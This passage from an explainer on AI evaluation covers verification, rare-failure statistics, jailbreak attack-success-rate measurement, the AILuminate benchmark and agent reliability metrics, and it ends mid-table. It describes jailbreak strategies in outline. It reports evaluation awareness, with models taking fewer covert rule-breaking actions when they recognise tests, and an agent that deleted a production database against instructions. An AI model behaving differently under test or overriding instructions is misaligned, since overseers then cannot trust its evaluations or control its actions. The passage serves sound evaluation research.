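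The main shortcut is to work out the range of each unit separately. This can fail even on a toy network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two units, $a=\max(0,x)$ and $b=\max(0,x-0.2)$. The verifier has to prove that the margin of the right class over its rival, $a-b+0.1$, is always positive. Since $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 0.8, the shortcut only shows that the margin is at least −0.7, so the proof fails. But $a$ can't be 0 while $b$ is 0.8, because both depend on the same $x$. The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the problem at $x=0.2$. In the lower part, $b$ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.1. In the upper part, $b$ equals $x-0.2$ and the margin is exactly 0.3.

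Real verifiers use tighter estimates and split only where they have to, but each unit they split can double the number of cases. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, combines splitting with fast estimates on graphics processors. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers ranked 13 tools and still call neural network verification an open problem.

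Even a correct proof can fail to hold for the network that someone runs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs could no longer overturn another tool's proof. The organisers admit that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

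Language models are much larger than the networks in these competitions, and a small distance between two sentences is harder to define than one between two pictures. Some guarantees avoid both problems by checking the prompt with a filter instead of analysing the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers an attacker who adds a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request on its own.

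The proof is short and holds for a model of any size, but it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. The guarantee also takes a lot of computation if the extra tokens can go anywhere in the prompt, because there are about 75 million ways to delete five tokens from a 100-token prompt.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Without a proof, an evaluator can count failures. Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of all inputs and the evaluator tests it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from those it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. If the system passes every test, the failure rates worth taking seriously are those that give such a clean run at least a 5% chance:

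$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \;\lesssim\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The cap on the smoothing radius comes from the same calculation, with each "cat" classification counted as a passed test.

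The tests have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 300 questions in ten paraphrases each, and the model treats the paraphrases alike, the evaluator effectively has 300 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. The table gives this goal and two harder ones, with times that assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

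| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Measure a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement, if it is real | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

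A single death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone and need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios.

How long a road test takes depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a manufacturer can hardly put 100,000 cars on the road without releasing them, and the test was supposed to help decide whether to release them. In another message, a participant objects that nobody would start a road test knowing nothing about the car, so the useful question is how much the miles add to engineers' existing confidence. The participant also warns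 that old miles count in full only if nothing changes, so strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero.

### Failures too rare to sample

An evaluator who can run a system on a computer has a faster way to measure rare failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting, which physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how many particles get through a shield. The method requires a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class.

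1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest score among them is the first level, which about a tenth of all inputs reach.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that drops it below the level.
3. Keep the top tenth of the new set, which gives a higher level, and repeat.
4. Once at least a tenth of the inputs fail, stop and multiply the shares together.

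If it takes five rounds to get there and 30% of the last set fail, the failure rate is $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million. The method calculates the probability of a very rare event by multiplying the probabilities of a sequence of fairly common ones.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Random sampling with ten billion inputs per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found a violation of every one and took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for random sampling. It also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, for which exact verification wasn't feasible.

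The method needs a stopping point in case there are no failures to find, so it treats any failure rate below a chosen threshold as zero. Webb and colleagues warn that it may therefore not suit a system that faces an effective adversary. If one change in a trillion fools a classifier, random noise will almost never produce it, but an attacker following the gradient may find it in seconds. The failure rate under random changes and the minimal adversarial distance are different properties, and a network can be good on one and poor on the other.

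### Forecasting what a billion queries will bring out

Language models have a similar problem of scale, because developers test them on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy them to answer billions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if none has occurred.

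The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which also supplied the curve for the CLEVER score, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that the researchers fit to the ten worst queries in the evaluation set. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with every tenfold increase. The worst query in 100,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 60, although nothing in the evaluation came close to that.

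Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence.

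The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but they are not precise enough to set a safety limit.

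*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses such estimates to calculate the probability that at least one of $n$ future queries exceeds a danger threshold $\tau$. If a share $F(\tau)$ of queries is below the threshold, that probability is $1-F(\tau)^n$. When 99.99% of queries are below it, a deployment with 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The experiment split one pool of 7,725 queries into an evaluation set and a "deployment" set, so the two sets were alike by construction.

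### These questions, or questions like them

Most evaluations of language models report a score, such as 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) that such a score can be read as benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on exactly those 200 questions, or as generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions like them.

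If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger population, its generalised accuracy could be about 5.5 percentage points higher or lower, at 95% confidence. Repeating the same questions would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of questions. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it is better at that kind of question.

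Keller and colleagues recommend a technique common in other fields, the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_i$ and the question's difficulty $b_j$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

The method assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve, and the statistician estimates everything together from all the models' answers. In data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a plain average, with narrower margins of error. It requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of that curve, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

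A mixed model also separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions, which a single accuracy score doesn't do. In an example from NIST's announcement, *New Report*, a group of AI models scored about 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. The models were more consistent on the tables than on the arguments when they faced the same question again, but they varied more from question to question. Asking several times and taking the most common answer should therefore help more with the arguments.

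### When the tests don't resemble use

Apart from the proofs, every result so far relies on the test inputs coming from the same population as the inputs in use. Certified accuracy partly relies on this too. Each certificate holds for its own picture, but the 49% is an average over 500 ImageNet photographs, and the figure could be different for pictures from a hospital or a car.

A distribution shift breaks the assumption that tests and real inputs come from the same distribution, without anyone intending it. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests, but 1% of its real inputs are of a kind the tests left out, and it gets half of those wrong. These inputs alone give it a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound from the rule of three. More tests of the old kind would tighten the bound and make it more misleading. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied changes in the number of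 queries but not in the kind of query, and that attackers may adapt to the model.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, which breaks the assumption that inputs in use will resemble a random test sample. Someone who finds the one prompt in a million that defeats a filter can send it every time and post it online, so the failure rate in a random sample is a poor estimate of the failure rate under attack. Certificates are more reliable against attackers, but only for input changes within the certified radius.

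The assumption can also fail in a third, newer way, if a language model picks up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and behaves differently. Researchers call recognizing a test in this way "evaluation awareness". Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly turned up their pollution controls when their software detected an emissions test, although engineers had programmed them to do so.

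Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.01%, and it has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the evaluator would report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate in real cases.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured whether models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random test and one random real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would give 50%. The models studied are now more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The models were also asked directly whether they were seeing a test,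 and a model that can answer correctly when asked may not consider the question otherwise.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. The study used scenarios built to provoke such behaviour, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary use. It does show that a low failure rate in a recognisable test may partly result from the models' awareness of being tested.

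A larger sample doesn't correct for this, because the extra tests are as recognisable as the first ones. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, or they can collect evidence during use. A NIST report from March 2026 describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings, and Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries as an early warning. Monitoring doesn't require tests that resemble real use, but it provides evidence only after release.

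## What does an attack success rate tell us about a language model?

Testers often try to jailbreak a language model, which means writing a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as helping to build a phishing website. They usually report the result as an attack success rate. If attackers succeed with 65% of their requests against one model and 40% against another, the second model looks safer.

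Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They give the analogy of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, because more patients die in three years than in two. A reader who saw only the two survival rates wouldn't notice that they cover different periods.

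One successful attack shows that a failure is possible, so testers who only want to know that don't need a rate. Problems arise when people use the rates to rank models or attacks.

### What the rate estimates

A tester can try only some of the harmful requests that people might make, so the published rate is an estimate. With one attempt per request, it estimates the probability

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(R;P) = 1 \,\big]$$

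Here $P$ is a request drawn from a population $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests, $R$ is the model's response, and $s$ is a rule that gives 1 if the response counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model and number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two values of $\alpha$. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, for example, fails this condition. Measurement validity means that each published rate is a good estimate of its $\alpha$. A confidence interval establishes neither condition, because it accounts only for random variation from sampling.

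Giving two models the same test produces a misleading comparison if one developer has trained its model on the test questions. Some comparisons also don't need identical tests. To compare how much toxic speech a system produces in English and in French, testers need one definition of toxic speech but different questions.

### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single attempts. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every attempt, whatever the prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the others. Now the tester tries each prompt 100 times and counts a success for the attacker if any of the attempts works:

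$$\text{A: } 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\% \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 1\%$$

If prompt $i$ works with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the attack success rate after $K$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$ over all prompts. A model with a single-attempt rate of 1% can therefore have a 100-attempt rate anywhere from 1%, if 1% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, to 63%, if every prompt works 1% of the time.

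Which model is worse depends on the attacker. A patient attacker can get almost anything out of model A, since 500 attempts raise the success rate to over 99%. Most attackers will get nothing from model B however long they try, but anyone who has one of the bad prompts succeeds at once and can share that prompt with others.

Published comparisons have mixed up these two kinds of rate. In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an established one on a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for the established one. But for their own attack they collected 392 responses to each prompt, had a program pick the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if the judge agreed. For the established attack they collected one response per prompt. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working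 at least once in 392 tries.

This shows that the 89% and the 31% measure different things, not that the established attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given the established attack 392 tries too.

The 392 responses came from 49 settings for how the model picks its words, some more random than others, with eight responses under each. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable. To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under every setting. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except under the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

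For example, suppose a more random setting raises one prompt's chance of success from 0 to 5% and lowers another's from 90% to 85%. The average is still 45%, but the first prompt now has a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 tries, and the second is still almost certain to. The added randomness makes the model less like B and more like A. On a smaller version of Llama 2, the single-attempt rate also rose more noticeably, so repetition doesn't always explain the whole increase.

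Repeating a plain request also makes a strong baseline for judging jailbreaks. In 2024 Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 tries per request, but tried each plain request only once for comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times under a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

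The two groups used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable either. Still, it is hard to attribute a 60% success rate to a jailbreak if asking the plain question 50 times might succeed more often. Anyone who reports success over many tries should show that the attack beats repeating the plain question the same number of times.

### Which attacks count

Testers also differ in how they combine the results of several attacks. Suppose a tester has three jailbreaks and 90 harmful requests, and each jailbreak works on a different 30 of the requests. The attack success rate is 100% if a request counts as a success when any of the jailbreaks works on it, but 33% if the tester reports the rate of the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the name "Top-1" for both methods.

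The 100% figure is useful to an attacker who has time to try all three jailbreaks, while the 33% figure is useful to someone who wants one jailbreak that works on everything. Both rates tend to rise as the tester adds more jailbreaks to choose from, so they partly measure the size of the collection.

An attack success rate may overestimate how often a jailbreak works on new requests if the tester developed the jailbreak on the same requests used to measure the rate, just as a model's accuracy on its training data overestimates its accuracy on new data. The rate can also depend on whether the tester developed the attack on the target model or transferred it from another model.

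Many papers leave these choices unclear, and the published code often omits the calculation. Nobody can recompute a 392-try rate as a single-try rate unless the testers recorded every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

### What the attackers ask for

An attack success rate is evidence about safety only if the requests are harmful. Chu and colleagues tested models with 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without a jailbreak, the models answered 31% to 52% of them, and up to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

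Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests. The adult content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these doesn't seem to violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would have been a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign posts, without giving it enough details to do so, which meant a model could reply "yes, tell me more about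 your campaign" without writing any posts.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If a model fails on 40% of requests about crime and 20% of those about hate speech, it may be weaker on crime, or the crime requests may have been harder to resist. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets came from real users' requests, the comparison would show which kind of harm the model contributes to more often in practice, but still not which kind it resists better when the requests are equally hard to resist.

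### How judges change the rate

A test with thousands of responses is too large for people to read, so testers usually have another language model judge them. Suppose the judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it also counts as successes. If a share $p$ of the attacks really succeeded, the judge will on average report a rate of

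$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve this for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If the observed rate $q$ is 20% and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the true attack success rate is $(0.2-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)$, or 12.5%. In a test of 2,000 attacks, 250 would then succeed. The judge would count 225 of those as successes, along with 175 of the 1,750 attacks that failed. That gives 400 reported successes, or 20% of all attacks, and 44% of those reported successes are errors.

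The correction is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it. If the FPR is actually 0.15, the same observed rate of 20% is corrected to 6.7%, about half the first answer. With an FPR of 0.1 and an observed rate of 8%, the formula gives an impossible −2.5%. Unless a negative result is due to chance in a small sample, it means the error rates are wrong for these responses.

Comparisons of attack success rates between models may well be wrong, because a judge doesn't make the same mistakes on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other. These figures would result if the judge had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the first model, and rates of 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. With these error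 rates, the judge is more likely to label the first model's responses harmful, whether or not they are.

Several studies from 2024 suggest that this happens in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Their judges also gave conflicting results about which of two Claude models was easier to attack. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

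A judge's errors can also vary between attacks. Mei and colleagues found that judges often count a response as harmful when the model has only made up something useless. An attack that confuses the model may produce more of these responses and so look more successful than it is. For another attack, a judge that searches for certain phrases detected no successes on any model, while their proposed judge gave success rates of up to 43%.

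Most of this evidence is about outdated models and judges, and newer judges may be better. But a newer judge's overall accuracy wouldn't be enough to show that the success rates it produces are reliable, as the example with 60% and 46% shows. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few studies of jailbreaks do.

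### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

The most organised attempt to standardise these choices comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks with companies and universities. In October 2025 it published a draft jailbreak benchmark (version 0.5). *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which builds on AILuminate, an existing MLCommons test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests.

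The test sends a model 1,200 requests in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime and privacy, and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. It then applies a set of publicly known jailbreaks to every request and sends the results to the same model. The headline figure is the difference:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge considers harmless. Despite its name, the gap measures robustness and not resilience.

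As with image classifiers, the drop can be small even when a model performs poorly both with and without an attack, but Goel and colleagues also report a grade for each condition. The grades are based on a comparison with a reference model. The cut-offs on MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply that the judge found about 15.4% of the reference model's responses harmful.

| Grade | Rule for the share of harmful responses | Cut-offs |
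|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference model does | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference model's share | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times that share | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times that share | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times that share | 46.3% or more |

"Good" here means about as safe as a competitive chatbot at the time, and a model with this grade may give harmful responses to more than one in five requests. Because there are only five grades, a model drops a grade if its rate of harmful responses rises from 23% to 24%, but not if it rises from 24% to 46%.

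Goel and colleagues tested 39 unnamed text models with public weights. Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse. Thirty-five dropped at least one grade, and six of those dropped two. No model was graded above Good under attack. The drop was largest for hate speech (26 points) and smallest for sexual content (6 points), where the models had been least safe before the attacks.

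The averages don't show how widely the jailbreaks' effects varied. All but one of the jailbreaks lowered some model's safe rate by more than 30 points, but all but one also raised at least one model's safe rate. In a smaller test of five models that accept pictures, one jailbreak worked every time on one model and never on another.

The benchmark gives every jailbreak equal weight, so weak ones reduce the gap. If two jailbreaks lower the safe rate by 40 and 20 points, the average is 30. If the testers add three more that do nothing, it falls to 12, though the model is no harder to attack. A real attacker would use the jailbreak that works, just as someone attacking an image classifier would pick the worst kind of change. Goel and colleagues say that the grades aren't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

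### How much of the gap comes from the judge?

To choose a judge, Goel and colleagues altered 921 items with the jailbreaks and tested five candidates on them. The table shows each judge's errors and the rate it would measure, by the formula above, for a model whose true rate of harmful responses is 20%.

| Candidate | Harmful responses it missed | Harmless responses it called harmful | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
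|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

The same model could therefore get any grade from Very Good to Poor, depending on the judge. Candidate 4 comes closest to the truth, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at this particular rate. Goel and colleagues chose candidate 1 because they considered it worse to miss a harmful response than to raise a false alarm. They acknowledge that this judge isn't accurate enough for a final benchmark, but argue that it gives stable results and that comparing models with a reference compensates for some of the noise. This comparison compensates fully only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every model.

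The published results suggest that the judge's false-positive rate on the 921 items, 29.7%, does not apply to every model. If it did, even a perfectly safe model would get an attack success rate of about 29.7% and a grade of Fair. But at least two models earned a Good under attack, which requires a rate below 23.1%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of their harmless responses.

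The judge must also have raised fewer false alarms about responses to the plain requests, because it flagged only 20.1% of them as harmful on average. Either attacks make the judge more likely to flag harmless responses, or the 921 items were unusually hard to judge. The first possibility would inflate the Resilience Gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses to plain requests and 29.7% under attack. A model that never gave a harmful response would then have a gap of about 20 points, as large as the average Goel and colleagues measured. Jailbreaks do work on many models, but the published figures can't show how much of the gap is real.

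The next version, 0.7, dealt with this problem by publishing no results, and MLCommons (2026) presented it as a methodology rather than a benchmark. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody had yet analysed the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, and that releasing comparative results without that analysis "would risk misleading interpretation". Chouldechova and colleagues raised the same concern, but benchmark developers rarely withhold results because of it.

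Version 0.7 instead sorts jailbreaks by how they work. Its four broad families are rewording a request, encoding it, openly telling the model to set its rules aside, and arranging the parts of a prompt in a certain way. Every jailbreak belongs in exactly one category, so different testers should sort it the same way. Maple and colleagues want to keep well-known jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a role, from dominating the test. If a later version of a benchmark uses a different mix of attacks, models can appear to improve when only the test has changed.

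For version 1.0, Goel and colleagues want results that other organisations can reproduce, attacks generated by code that outsiders can audit, and a check of the judge on each family of attacks. They had planned to release it in early 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as its draft release.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

A better judge and a balanced set of jailbreaks would make the rates easier to compare, but the rates would still come from attacks that the developers could have seen beforehand. A developer can train a model to refuse those particular jailbreaks, which lowers its attack success rate even if new ones still work. Defences that pass a fixed set of tests have often failed against attacks designed for them, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with thirteen defences for image classifiers.

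The AILuminate test also uses a single message per attempt, while a real attacker can read a refusal and adjust the next message. Cisco (2026) argues that such tests, including AILuminate, systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep adjusting their approach. Cisco benefits if buyers believe this because it sells products that protect AI systems, but the limitation is real, and Maple and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that take several messages.

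An evaluator can allow for persistent attackers by reporting the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, which would at least distinguish model A from model B. An evaluator can also measure the attacker's effort directly. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each of them reliably.

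## How is the reliability of AI agents measured?

A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs it to work nearly every time, whereas someone attacking a chatbot needs only one success in many tries. An agent takes many steps to finish a task, and each step can go wrong. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

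Many agent benchmarks report a single success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes when it attempts each one once. Two agents that both score 80% may differ in how consistently they fail. One may fail the same fifth of the tasks every time, so its users can learn not to give it those tasks, while the other fails a different fifth on every run. Their failures may also differ in severity. A success rate counts a misfiled document the same as a July 2025 incident described in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an entire production database despite instructions not to.

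### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents as customer service staff for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records while following a written policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The conversation varies between runs of the same task.

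To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, because they can test several attempts at a piece of code and keep one that works. The names are easy to confuse. For example, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which studies how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, quotes a pass^8 result from τ-bench as "pass@8".

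An agent that solves each task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. One that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. A single-run success rate of 90% is consistent with any pass^8 between these two figures. Similarly, an attack's success rate on a single attempt doesn't determine its success rate after a hundred attempts.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, and 61% if it had always solved some tasks and never the others. The tasks must therefore have varied a lot in difficulty, and on many of them the result still depended on luck.

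Testers don't know the true probabilities, so they run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$ and estimate its contribution as

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The estimate can be far too low or too high for a single task, but its average over many tasks is right. For example, if an agent with a true success rate of 90% succeeds in nine of ten runs, the estimate for pass^8 is only 20%. The same agent succeeds in all ten runs about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. To find out how many runs are needed for a stable average success rate, *VitaBench* (2025) compared averages over smaller numbers of runs with the average over all 32 runs.

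*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run success rate to separate consistency from capability. The ratio is the probability that an agent will solve a randomly chosen task in all of the next $k-1$ runs, given that it solved the task once. GPT-4o's ratio on the shop tasks is 25/61, or 41%. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others has a perfect ratio of 1, so the ratio is only useful alongside the success rate.

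The formula for pass^k also assumes that the runs of a task are independent. In real use, a faulty update or an outage can make a thousand runs fail at once. Such shared causes make long strings of successes or failures more likely than the formula predicts.

Dependence is a bigger problem when one agent checks another's work. Suppose the first agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases and the second overlooks 10% of mistakes. If these errors are independent, 1% of cases end with an undetected mistake. If the two agents share blind spots, up to 10% could. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against simply multiplying their reliabilities.

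### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University proposed a broader set of measurements in February 2026, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when given the same task again. Robustness here is whether it copes with faults and ordinary changes in conditions, not attacks. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

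The table lists the twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The last column comes from Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a profile of a small Anthropic model on τ-bench's airline tasks, 42.3% of which it solved.

| Dimension | What the metric covers | How the team calculates it | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
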